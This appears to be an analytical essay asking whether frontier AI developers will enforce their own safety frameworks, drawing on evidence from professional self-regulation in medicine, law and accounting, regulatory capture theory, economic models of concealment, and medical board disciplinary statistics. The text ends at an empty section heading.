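# Will AI developers enforce the safety rules they write for themselves? Evidence from self-regulating professions

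## What self-regulation, regulatory capture and AI safety frameworks are

Self-regulation means that the people or companies bound by a set of rules also write them, judge breaches of them, or both. Doctors and lawyers in English-speaking countries have long worked under some form of it, on the grounds that few outsiders know enough medicine or law to judge them. The companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers, now do something similar. At least twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company applies its own framework, interprets the test results, and can rewrite the framework.

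Whether developers will enforce these rules on themselves depends on whether they will follow a rule when doing so hurts their business, for instance by delaying a model that a rival is about to match. It also depends on whether they will interpret and revise the rules honestly. If a company releases a model that its own framework required it to hold back, outsiders can point to the breach. But if it decides that an ambiguous test result falls just short of the limit, it has formally complied. Self-serving interpretation means reading, applying or revising a rule in the way that suits the party it binds, whether or not anyone at the company notices the bias.

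A safety rule with costly consequences can make a developer less honest in applying it. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first framework in 2023, its co-founder McCandlish admitted that a company which both releases and tests models faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic later gave a similar worry as a reason for rewriting the policy. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that it had an incentive not to find that a model had reached a higher danger level, because that finding would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause.

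Most of the long-run evidence on self-regulation comes from the professions, and it applies only partly to AI developers. A medical board judges many individual doctors, and when it suspends one, that doctor loses income while the rest of the profession keeps working. An AI safety framework binds only the company that wrote it, so a developer that holds back a model bears the loss itself.

### Professions and their bargain with the state

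*Regulation of Professions* (2011), a handbook chapter, defines a profession as an occupation that needs a specialised skill, learned at least partly through intellectual training. Its practitioners provide a service that calls for a high degree of integrity, and they deal with clients directly or as fiduciaries, meaning that they must put the client's interests first. Lawyers, physicians, pharmacists, accountants and engineers all fit this definition. Professions also usually have control over who may enter, a code of conduct, and a body that can punish people who break the code. These features matter more for discipline than the nature of the work does.

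American medicine combines state regulation with standards set by the profession. State law gives licensed physicians a monopoly over medical practice (White, 2014, *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*), and applicants for a licence must pass tests and complete a minimum of education and training. The state boards that issue licences are public bodies, but most of their members are physicians. The boards routinely adopt the standards that the profession's own organisations set for medical schools, and their conduct rules draw on the profession's codes of ethics. Private specialty boards also certify physicians. This certification is legally voluntary, but most physicians get it because hospitals use it to decide who may practise on their premises and insurers use it to decide whom they will pay.

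The usual justification for self-regulation is a gap in knowledge between professionals and the public. Patients, for example, cannot easily tell a good physician from a bad one. In 1886, a British Columbia legislator argued for a medical bill on the grounds that people generally discovered incompetence "when the mischief had been done". *Professional Self-Regulation and the Public Interest in Canada*, Adams's study of 150 years of legislative records and policy reports, quotes the speech. The same gap makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a profession disciplines its members properly, which is one cause of the leniency discussed in the next section.

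Sociologists use the term "regulative bargain" for the deal in which the state lets a profession run its own affairs and the profession promises to use that power for the public's benefit. In Gorman's more specific version, quoted by Stan Lester, professional communities get freedom from external regulation "in return for their commitment to regulate their members' conduct". Early statutes openly stated both sides of the exchange. The preamble to Ontario's dental act of 1868 described the act as protecting the public and as giving dentists "certain privileges and protection".

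Scholars disagree about the professions' motives. Some, from Émile Durkheim to Eliot Freidson, hold that self-regulating professions can serve the public while pursuing their own interests. Others, following Max Weber, see the talk of public interest as a tactic for keeping competitors out and incomes up. Adams's records cannot settle the disagreement because they mostly show what legislators said they believed, and early legislators mostly said that raising the profession's standards would protect everyone. The records also show that this belief later weakened. After a run of scandals, British reformers gave lay members (people from outside the profession) the majority of seats on the bodies that regulate doctors and lawyers. Australia moved to government-appointed regulators that take advice from the professions. Canada largely kept the older model.

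AI developers never made quite this kind of bargain. No legislature gave them a protected market in exchange for policing themselves, and Anthropic described its first framework, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, as protocols it was "unilaterally adopting". The frameworks still count as self-regulation. Lester points out that the picture of a state delegating power by statute is only partial, because it fits best where the law compels practitioners to submit to the regulator. But without such a bargain, the state has no licence to withdraw if a developer breaks its commitments.

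The nearest thing to a bargain came in September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits. Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stay with self-regulation for the major developers. As the headline's "morally binding" suggests, the commitment created no legal duty.

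### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which a rule-maker or enforcer comes to serve the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. Critics often blame it when a regulator is lenient with an industry. The best-known source of the idea is a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation* argues that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by the industry and "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

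Stigler treated regulation as a product that political parties supply to industries in exchange for votes and resources. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power in four main ways: to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or promote complementary ones, and fix prices. Texas and Louisiana, for example, once capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if the truck served two or more railway stations, where it competed with trains, and at 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The public puts up little resistance because each voter loses only a small amount, often too little to justify the effort of finding out about it.

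Stigler argued that occupations also seek regulation for their own benefit. Licensing makes it a crime to do the work without a licence, which protects the incomes of licence holders. He tested this on eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, by checking whether American states had licensed them sooner where they were larger and more urban, and so better able to organise. He found some support, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, make the more damaging objection that the same pattern would have appeared if legislators had licensed occupations wherever the public most needed protection. They also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that his thesis fits poorly with the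 deregulation of airlines and trucking a few years later, or with the environmental rules that industry opposed but failed to stop.

Later writers narrowed the concept. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces the definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, which requires that regulation be consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, places capture on a scale from weak to strong. He and Moss think people diagnose it too quickly. Their example, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president to leave the new railway commission alone, because such a body would grow more inclined "to take the business and railroad view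 of things". The letter proves only that one lawyer with an interest in the matter expected the railways to capture the commission, but scholars have cited it ever since as proof that they did.

Capture in this sense requires a public regulator with its own mandate and an outside industry that diverts it from that mandate. A professional body that belonged to its members from the start is different. In the traditional Canadian model, licensed practitioners elected the board that governed them, so they didn't need to take it over. Such a board can also be lenient without the "intent and action" that Carpenter and Moss require, simply because its members view a colleague's mistake as fellow practitioners. American medical boards fall between the two cases because they are public in law but made up mostly of doctors. Stigler would presumably have said that the profession acquired them when they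 were created.

AI safety frameworks are even less independent of the developers they cover than a member-owned board is of its members. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and finds that developers' voluntary commitments leave "no external apparatus to capture in the first place". The developers design the standards, run the evaluations and decide how to act on the results. Rost takes this to mean that disclosure alone cannot fix the problem, since the company would control both the information it releases and the official interpretation of it. This is somewhat overstated, because outsiders can read published frameworks and test results and draw their own conclusions, even if they cannot make the company act on them. By Rost's own account, the ratings behind the comparison are one analyst's judgments. They also cannot separate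 the effect of weak institutions from the effect of very capable models.

Capture still matters for AI wherever a public body is involved. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have based legislation on the companies' frameworks, and an industry can try to shape a statute or a regulator as Stigler described.

### How an AI safety framework works

The frameworks differ in vocabulary but share a basic procedure:

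1. The developer names a danger. Most frameworks cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and models that can act autonomously in dangerous ways.
2. It sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. One common threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making such a weapon.
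3. It tests the model, both with standard evaluations and with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security against theft. If it cannot make the safeguards good enough, it holds the model back.

Specialists call a rule of this form an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the versions in force around the end of 2025 and finds that the required responses varied a good deal. OpenAI's framework had two levels. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm and required safeguards and security controls. A model at "Critical" could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI was to halt development until its protections met a specified standard.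 Meta also had a "High" level, but its policy was not to release a model that reached it.

Each step leaves room for judgment, such as how much help to a novice counts as meaningful, and whether a model that failed a test lacks the ability or was tested badly. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. Developers can also use this judgment cautiously. In 2025 several announced that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards.

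Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. That version focused on catastrophic risks, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" directly caused by an AI model (Anthropic, 2023). It also committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced beyond what its safety procedures could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined them later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

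### Two senses of "members"

The members of a profession are individual practitioners. In AI, "members" can refer to companies or to people, so a claim about leniency toward members means something different in each case.

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds to police itself. Its members are companies, and it can punish them. AI developers have been trying to build one. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and investment firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards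 body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body had that name by the end of the month. Such a body would have companies judge their competitors.

Inside a single developer, the nearest counterpart to a profession's members is the company's own teams. One team builds a model, another tests it, and executives decide whether to release it, all on the same payroll. Legal scholars have studied similar arrangements in other industries as meta-regulation, which *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) describes as deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations. Staff judging their own company's work may be tempted to protect a colleague or the launch date. A company judging a competitor might be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment later, or harsh because it would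 gain the customers. Evidence about doctors who hesitate to punish other doctors does not automatically apply to either situation. From here on, "members" means individual practitioners in a profession and companies in an industry body, and the people inside one developer are its staff or its teams.

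## Why a profession with exclusive expertise goes easy on its members

A professional body can go easy on its members even if nobody on it sets out to protect a guilty colleague. Clients cannot judge expert work, so the state leaves the judging to experts. Those experts decide what counts as good practice, hold most of the evidence about bad practice, and hear the cases. When they punish someone, they harm a colleague to benefit future clients, most of whom they will never meet.

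### Clients who cannot judge what they buy

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known explanation of why clients have to rely on trust. He argued that nearly everything unusual about the medical market comes from uncertainty. People who buy bread every week soon learn which baker is good, but a patient with a severe illness gets few trials. Recovery is also unpredictable even with good care, so a bad outcome does not prove that the treatment was bad. Patients cannot easily solve this by buying information, because a patient who knew enough to value the physician's knowledge would already have it. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that its quality is expensive to judge even after purchase.

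Arrow argued that patients make up for this with trust. The promise of best practice becomes "part of the commodity the physician sells", although patients cannot thoroughly inspect it. Physicians protect that trust by avoiding the look of ordinary business, for example by not advertising or openly competing on price. Arrow explained licensing as the result of public demand for strict entry requirements. He called this explanation "perhaps the naive one" but preferred it to the theory that physicians built a monopoly to raise their incomes. He accepted that physicians gain from keeping others out but doubted that they could have won the restrictions without wider public pressure. The economist Reuben Kessel raised the difficulty that matters most for discipline, which Arrow reported in a footnote. Entry requirements guarantee training, "not continued good performance as medical technology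 changes", so somebody still has to decide who may go on practising.

The sociologist Magali Sarfatti Larson was much less charitable about motives. Her 1977 book *The Rise of Professionalism* describes professions as groups that built themselves a sheltered market and used it to turn scarce expertise into monopoly income and middle-class status. She called this the "professional project". Such projects usually aim to control entry to an occupation while securing some freedom for it to regulate itself (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, *Professions and organizations*, 2011). Larson has since criticised her own book, and in *Professions Today* she asks whether scholars should still study professions separately from other knowledge-based occupations.

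The disagreement between Arrow and Larson matters less for discipline than it seems to, because on either account practitioners end up judging each other, since the state believes nobody else can. Arrow even conceded that this belief matters more than the facts. He wrote that physicians may once have known little more than their patients, but both groups believed that physicians knew much more and behaved accordingly.

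### What insiders do with their authority

Eliot Freidson, a sociologist of medicine, argued that autonomy itself produces lax discipline. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) summarises the argument of his 1970 book *Profession of Medicine*. In Freidson's account, the state grants a profession autonomy once the public believes that its members are committed to service, whether or not they are. No outsider can then check them, so they are free to let standards slip. Freidson thought that doctors had come to hold "a self-deceiving vision of the objectivity and reliability" of their knowledge, and that they sincerely believed they were regulating themselves. He blamed the structure of the profession rather than the character of its members.

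Freidson's evidence came partly from watching doctors at work. *Medical Personnel*, his encyclopedia article from the late 1960s, describes a study that he and Buford Rhea made of a large American group practice with strong academic ties. The doctors there depended on one another and could see a good deal of one another's work, but each tended to keep complaints about a colleague private. One doctor might know of a missed diagnosis and another of a careless referral by the same colleague, and nobody put the two together. The group could not organise a response unless a doctor had personally offended everyone. It also had no penalties between a talking-to and expulsion.

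Freidson compares this with a study by Mary Goss of a clinic that did have formal supervision. Senior doctors there reviewed case records and had the right to order changes in treatment, but they very rarely did so. Instead they gave advice, which junior doctors could reject as long as they could justify their choice and took responsibility for the result.

American doctors usually sanctioned a colleague they distrusted by no longer referring patients to him, which Freidson, borrowing the term, calls the boycott. This protects their own patients, but the colleague keeps practising and eventually finds a circle of doctors with similar standards, where those who disapprove of his work can no longer see it. Freidson admitted that the evidence was "slender", and two studies of American medical practices cannot establish how professions in general behave. They do show how leniency can arise before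 any disciplinary hearing, since a board may have no case to hear if colleagues never pass on what they know.

Formal regulation did not fill the gap, because American medical licensing has concentrated on unprofessional or criminal behaviour. White describes a longstanding reluctance to evaluate clinical performance. According to *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, physicians also invoked their individual autonomy to obstruct the profession's attempts to monitor the quality of their work, even though this monitoring was part of what the profession owed under the regulative bargain.

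Some sociologists thought the problem would shrink over time. Marie Haug argued that computerised information and a better-educated public were weakening doctors' monopoly on knowledge. John McKinlay argued that corporate employers were taking control of doctors' work. Freidson, quoted by Wolinsky, replied that doctors keep gaining new knowledge as the public catches up with the old, and that employed doctors still take their orders from other doctors. The second reply matters more for discipline, because a hierarchy can greatly reduce individual doctors' freedom while leaving every judgment about medical quality inside the profession.

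### How far courts defer to professional opinion

A harmed client can also sue, and a court could demand more care than the profession does. English judges were long reluctant to do so in medical cases. John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, fractured both hip sockets in 1954 during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether these precautions were worth their risks. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

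The *Bolam* test lets a profession largely set its own legal standard. A doctor's practice meets the standard if some respectable group of doctors supports it, even if most doctors do something else or another practice is safer. The witnesses who can testify to that support are also doctors.

The House of Lords limited the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble had suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. The hospital accepted that she should have come, but experts disagreed about whether proper care would then have required her to put a tube into his airway. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, even if other doctors share it. But they expected judges to do this very rarely, and the boy's family lost.

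*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) went further, but on a narrower question. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a risk of about 9–10% that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention it, because she thought that serious harm to the baby was unlikely and that women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did stick, and the baby suffered severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant, even if professional custom is not to mention it. Custom still largely governs diagnosis and treatment, and in 2023 the same court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* that professional opinion also decides which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to mention.

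An American shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), set out the opposite principle. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Working radios would have brought weather warnings in time for the tugs to shelter, but most tug owners did not yet supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. American judges have mostly not applied this principle to doctors. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington State's highest court held two eye specialists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although their profession's standard did not call for one at that age.

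Hand didn't need to be a sailor to weigh the price of a radio against the loss of a barge, but few judges could weigh the risks and benefits of a contested surgical technique. Courts therefore provide the weakest check where the gap in expertise between judges and practitioners is widest. These rulings leave disciplinary boards free to demand more than negligence law does, but a board of practitioners starts from the same professional opinion that courts defer to.

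### Who pays for strictness

A doctor who loses their licence also loses their livelihood, and the people who decide to revoke it may have trained at the same school or made a similar mistake. They will also have to meet any stricter standard they set. Each future patient, by contrast, gains only a slightly lower chance of seeing a bad doctor, and will never know it. Stigler saw the same imbalance in government regulation, where each voter loses too little to fight a rule that enriches an industry.

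Members of a profession also share a reputation, which could make them either stricter or more lenient with each other. *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* (Evans and Guinnane, 2005) observes that professional associations often complain that lower-quality groups offering a similar service damage their good name. On that reasoning, honest practitioners should want to be rid of dishonest ones. But publicly expelling someone also shows clients that the profession contained a bad practitioner, and they may wonder how many remain. A hidden fault does the other members no such damage. The honest majority therefore has a strong interest in preventing faults but much less interest in making them public.

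### The case for professional autonomy

There are also serious arguments for professional autonomy. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that long training teaches professionals to put the client's interests first and to apply general scientific standards. If so, most of them need little policing. Freidson accepted that such values might explain why doctors did not routinely abuse their freedom, but pointed out that people also expect competence and honesty from plumbers.

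Parsons, like Alexander Carr-Saunders and P. A. Wilson before him, also argued that medicine requires complex judgment and risk-taking, so any regulation of it has to be loose. A board that punished every bad outcome would lead doctors to avoid difficult patients. Freidson answered that medicine rests on fairly precise knowledge and that much everyday practice is routine. He noted that American courts recognise some medical errors as obvious from the facts alone. He suspected that doctors exaggerate the uncertainty of their work because each bears personal blame for failure. His answer works well for errors such as leaving an instrument inside a patient, but much less well for reasonable risks that turned out badly, where leniency may simply be good judgment.

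Control by colleagues can also be better than control by customers. A doctor who depends on attracting patients is under pressure to please them, perhaps by prescribing what they ask for. Freidson expected higher standards where doctors depend instead on referrals from colleagues who can see their work. White recounts that Freidson, in a later book, described professionalism as a "third logic", an alternative to competitive markets and bureaucracy.

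Chaserant and Harnay (2011), in *Reputation on a credence good market*, make this case with an economic model. In it, practitioners' individual reputations and the profession's collective reputation together make high quality more likely with self-regulation than without it. A profession's self-regulation could still be better than none while disciplining members less than clients would want.

### Two economic models of leniency

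Economists have tried to work out when a self-regulatory body would expose its own members. *A model of self-regulation* (Núñez, 2001) assumes that the body acts to protect its reputation. The body chooses how closely to watch its members, who cheat less when it watches more closely. Clients can't see how closely it watches or whether members cheat. They learn only whether the body has announced a fraud, and they use that to guess whether it is vigilant. Some bodies can be vigilant more easily than others, but all of them want clients to think they are vigilant.

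Announcing a fraud can make a professional body look either vigilant or lax. A vigilant body deters fraud, so it has less to find. If it still catches more than a lax body would, an announcement is a sign of vigilance, and the body can benefit from exposing fraud. But if cheating is so common under a lax body that even careless checks find plenty of it, an announcement is a sign of laxity. The body then covers up whatever it finds and has no reason to look, so its members cheat as much as they like. Núñez concluded that self-regulation offers "scant incentive" to monitor quality and expose fraud, though public regulation alongside it can strengthen the incentive.

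Lima and Núñez (2015), in *Does self-regulation work?*, tested a simplified version on 204 students in Chile. Some students played the body and others the public. Each body was equally likely to be vigilant or lax. In some sessions, vigilant bodies detected faults 80% of the time and lax ones 20%, so the announcement of a detected fault should have raised the public's estimate that the body was vigilant from 50% to 80%. In other sessions the experimenters swapped the two rates, so the same announcement should have lowered the estimate to 20%.

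When the experimenters presented the game as one about self-regulation and told players the detection rates, the bodies exposed 88% of the faults they detected if vigilant bodies caught more faults than lax ones, and 35% if lax bodies caught more. Players who did not know the rates exposed about 75% in the first six rounds, but those playing the public disagreed about what exposure meant. Lima and Núñez think real clients are in the same position, which would leave the reputational incentive "inherently ambiguous and weak". The 75% rate looks more encouraging than that, but the players were students who were not exposing colleagues or costing anyone a livelihood.

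In an earlier version of the theory, Núñez Errázuriz (2000), in *A repeated game of self regulation*, the body deals with the same clients indefinitely. They buy less from it for good once a fraud becomes public, no matter who revealed it. Hiding a discovered fraud is then always the better choice, since exposure brings the loss for certain and a cover-up brings it only if the news leaks. The body will pay for high vigilance only if its extra cost, c, satisfies this condition:

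c < (H − L) × d × g × (q − r) / (1 − d × (1 − g × q))

Here H is the body's income per period while clients trust it, L is its income per period after they stop, and d is the weight it puts on the next period. The chance of discovering fraud is q under low vigilance and r under high vigilance, and g is the chance that a discovered fraud leaks. If nothing leaks, g is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and no costly vigilance is worthwhile. Journalists or a public regulator can therefore make vigilance worthwhile for the body.

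The condition also requires q to be larger than r, which means that vigilance must deter so much cheating that the body finds less of it. In the 2001 model, exposure helps a body only in the opposite case, so no profession can meet both conditions. Even where exposure would help, it may not happen, because a guilty member who faces outside punishment may bribe the body to cover up (Nunez 2007, *Can self regulation work?*).

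*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulating body that cares only about its members' welfare. The body decides how often to investigate members for fraud and how heavily to punish it. Members then compete for customers by offering the best contracts they can under those rules. In the model, the body investigates less often than customers would choose, which gives members market power even though they still compete with one another. This is probably because, when cheating is hard to catch, customers have to let a practitioner earn more so that he has more to lose by cheating.

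Lax rules spare members from investigation unless the government threatens to enforce the rules itself, in which case they invite a government investigation on terms the body does not control. Under that threat, the body enforces more, but only just enough to keep the government out. The results of an experiment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* matched the model's predictions. If the model is right, a regulator that never intervenes may still be responsible for much of the discipline that a profession appears to impose on itself, and that discipline could fade if members stopped believing in the threat.

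### An illustration: when does exposing a fault pay?

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how these incentives combine. A professional body learns of a member's serious fault, which outsiders have not noticed. If the body exposes the fault, it loses 10 units in reputation and 2 in investigating, or 12 in total. If it covers up the fault, it loses 40 units if outsiders find out and nothing if they don't.

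The average loss from a cover-up is 40 units multiplied by the chance of discovery. Exposure brings a loss of 12 units, which is smaller only if the chance of discovery exceeds 12/40, or 30%. At a 10% chance, the average loss from a cover-up is 4 units, so a body that looks only at its own losses will stay silent.

| Change to the example | Cost of exposure | Cost of a discovered cover-up | Exposure pays if the chance of discovery exceeds |
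|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 40 | 30% |
| Investigation costs 6 units, not 2 | 16 | 40 | 40% |
| Exposure costs 20 units of reputation, not 10 | 22 | 40 | 55% |
| Exposure costs 4 units of reputation, not 10 | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| A discovered cover-up costs 80 units | 12 | 80 | 15% |
| A discovered cover-up costs 15 units | 12 | 15 | 80% |

If a professional body would lose less than 12 units from a discovered cover-up, it never benefits from exposing faults, even when discovery is certain. Exposure is always the better choice if clients admire the body for it and the gain in reputation outweighs the cost of investigating.

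A backstop regulator, meaning a public authority that can punish when self-regulation fails, can get the body to expose a fault by making discovery of a cover-up more likely or by increasing the loss it causes. Suppose the body loses 40 if a cover-up is discovered, and the chance of discovery is 20%. The average loss is only 8, so the body covers up. If the regulator's own inspections raise the chance to 35%, the average loss rises to 14 and the body exposes the fault. A fine that raises the loss on discovery from 40 to 70 has the same effect, because it also brings the average loss to 14.

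This calculation leaves out the harm to clients. Suppose that exposing the fault would spare future clients 8 units of harm, and that the body cared about this as much as about its own losses. The net loss from exposure would fall to 4, and the body would speak up whenever the chance of discovery was above 10%. Between 10% and 30%, its silence harms clients more than it benefits members.

The body can also avoid choosing between exposing a fault and hiding it by never looking for faults. If outsiders then find one, they can accuse it of carelessness but not of a cover-up, so it might lose 15 units instead of 40. At a 40% chance of discovery, it would lose an average of 6 units by not knowing about the fault and 12 by exposing it. The body would expose a fault it knew about, but it would do better not to know. Anthropic named a similar incentive when it rewrote its safety framework. Harsher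 penalties for cover-ups do not solve this problem, and may make it worse if the body can escape them by not investigating.

### Conditions that favour leniency

Six conditions make leniency likely. A profession can meet some of them without the others, and each one makes the rest harder to correct.

1. Exclusive expertise: clients and officials need the members' own help to tell good work from bad.
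2. Deference: courts, legislators and the public accept the members' view of what good practice requires, even when they could test it for themselves.
3. Shared reputation: exposing one member makes clients trust the others less, so innocent members also lose from openness.
4. Control of evidence: members hold the records and see the mistakes, and they can keep what they know to themselves or avoid finding out.
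5. Weak outside discovery: journalists, courts, whistleblowers and rivals seldom uncover a fault that the body has missed or hidden.
6. No backstop regulator: no public authority is both able and willing to step in, so the body has nothing to pre-empt by being strict.

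## How strictly medicine, law and accounting have disciplined their own

The conditions listed above make leniency likely, but only disciplinary records can show whether professional bodies have been lenient. The ideal test would compare the offences professionals committed with the punishments they received. Nobody has a full list of the offences, so researchers have counted punishments, compared their severity between countries, or followed up practitioners who had already got into trouble elsewhere. Most of this work concerns American doctors, and there is less evidence on lawyers and accountants.

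### An early critic from inside medicine

Robert Derbyshire, a former president of the Federation of State Medical Boards, concluded in *How effective is medical self-regulation?* (1983) that medical self-regulation was "of limited effectiveness", and blamed hospitals and organised medicine for many of the obstacles. *Character, Competence, and the Principles of Medical Discipline* (Sawicki, 2010) reports that boards disciplined roughly 0.06% of doctors a year between 1963 and 1972, and 0.14% in 1981. It also reports Derbyshire's estimate that 5% of doctors were incompetent or unscrupulous.

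The gap is smaller than it looks, because 5% is the share of doctors who were unfit at any one time and 0.06% is the share disciplined in a single year. If boards had disciplined a different 0.06% of doctors every year, they would have disciplined 1.8% over a 30-year career, or 4.2% at the 1981 rate. Many unfit doctors would still have practised for years before a board acted, but the 5% was one insider's estimate and could easily be too high or too low.

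By the Federation's count, the rate of discipline rose eightfold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. Patients were suing more often, consumer groups and journalists were criticising the boards, and states gave the boards more money and staff. Doctors kept their majorities on the boards throughout, so a profession can become stricter under outside pressure without losing control of its own discipline.

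### Whether doctors' control of a board makes it lenient

The best statistical study of the question, Law and Hansen's *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), found no sign that it does. They collected data on 65 American boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. For each board and year, they divided the number of disciplinary actions, from reprimands to the removal of licences, by the number of doctors the board licensed. The average was about 7 actions per 1,000 doctors. They then compared each board with itself over time, so that lasting differences between states could not distort the result, and allowed for national trends.

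Law and Hansen found that boards that could decide cases without consulting another state agency took 1.66 more actions per 1,000 doctors, or 23.5% above the average. If doctors had captured the boards, those with more independence from state government and more doctors should have disciplined less. The estimate for independence is only weakly significant, and it rests on the few boards that gained or lost independence during the period. Boards with more resources also disciplined more. Each additional board member per 1,000 doctors was associated with 1.14 more actions, and each additional full-time employee with 0.28 more.

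The share of lay members on a board made no statistically significant difference to the rate of disciplinary actions, but a sizeable effect is still possible. The estimate in the working-paper version of Law and Hansen (2009) implies that raising the lay share by ten percentage points would add about 0.5 actions per 1,000 doctors, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 fewer to 1.6 more. Lay people held between 10% and 30% of the seats on most boards and a majority on none, so the study cannot show what happens when doctors lose control of a board. Law and Hansen reply that boards usually need near-unanimity to act, which could give even a small lay minority real influence.

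An earlier study by Andrew Dolan and Nicole Urban, using data from 1960 to 1977, found that boards with more lay participation did discipline more often. Law and Hansen attribute the difference partly to method, since the earlier study did not compare each board with itself over time. They also suggest that by the 1990s insurers and the press were watching doctors so closely that the profession had its own reasons to be strict, so lay members made less difference.

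Lay members may also lack the knowledge to challenge the doctors they serve with. *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards* (Wojcieszak, 2021) found that more than half of the public members on American medical boards had no measurable medical experience or background. Adding outsiders is unlikely to change much if they are a minority, have no staff of their own and depend on the insiders to explain the evidence.

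### What a count of punishments leaves out

A medical board's discipline rate depends on both how many offences its doctors commit and how strictly it responds. For example, one board that licenses 1,000 doctors might take 7 actions against 50 offences, while another of the same size takes 5 against 10. The first has the higher rate, even though it left 43 offences unpunished and the second left only 5. Law and Hansen's method controls for differences in misconduct between states that stay constant over time, but it cannot show how many offences a board missed.

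The consumer group Public Citizen ranks state medical boards by their rate of serious disciplinary actions, meaning those that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practise. Oshel and Steinbrook, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, found 1.82 such actions a year per 1,000 doctors in Ohio and 0.17 in neighbouring Indiana. They assume that misconduct is equally common in every state. This assumption is too strong, but it is hard to believe that Ohio's doctors commit almost eleven times as much misconduct as Indiana's, so much of the gap probably comes from the boards.

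Disciplinary records can also be incomplete. Oshel and Steinbrook counted no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023 in a federal database. But the Pennsylvania Department of State lists 5 licence revocations, 17 suspensions and 11 voluntary surrenders for that board in the same year. Oshel and Steinbrook probably found none because reports to the database were missing.

Even an accurate count of disciplinary actions would mix very different offences. Medical boards have long concentrated on criminal or unprofessional behaviour, and Sawicki's examples include tax fraud and possessing marijuana. A board could therefore discipline doctors at a high rate and still rarely punish poor medical care.

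A better test is how often boards discipline doctors whom somebody else has already identified as a problem. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) collects findings that even a doctor with ten malpractice payouts had only a 33% chance of facing board discipline, and that more than half of the doctors whom hospitals had disciplined faced no board sanction. Malpractice payments are a poor guide to incompetence, because insurers sometimes settle weak claims and many injured patients never sue. The hospital figure is stronger evidence, because hospitals employ doctors who can judge the work, and hospitals have their own reasons to avoid a formal sanction.

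### Tennessee and the United Kingdom compared

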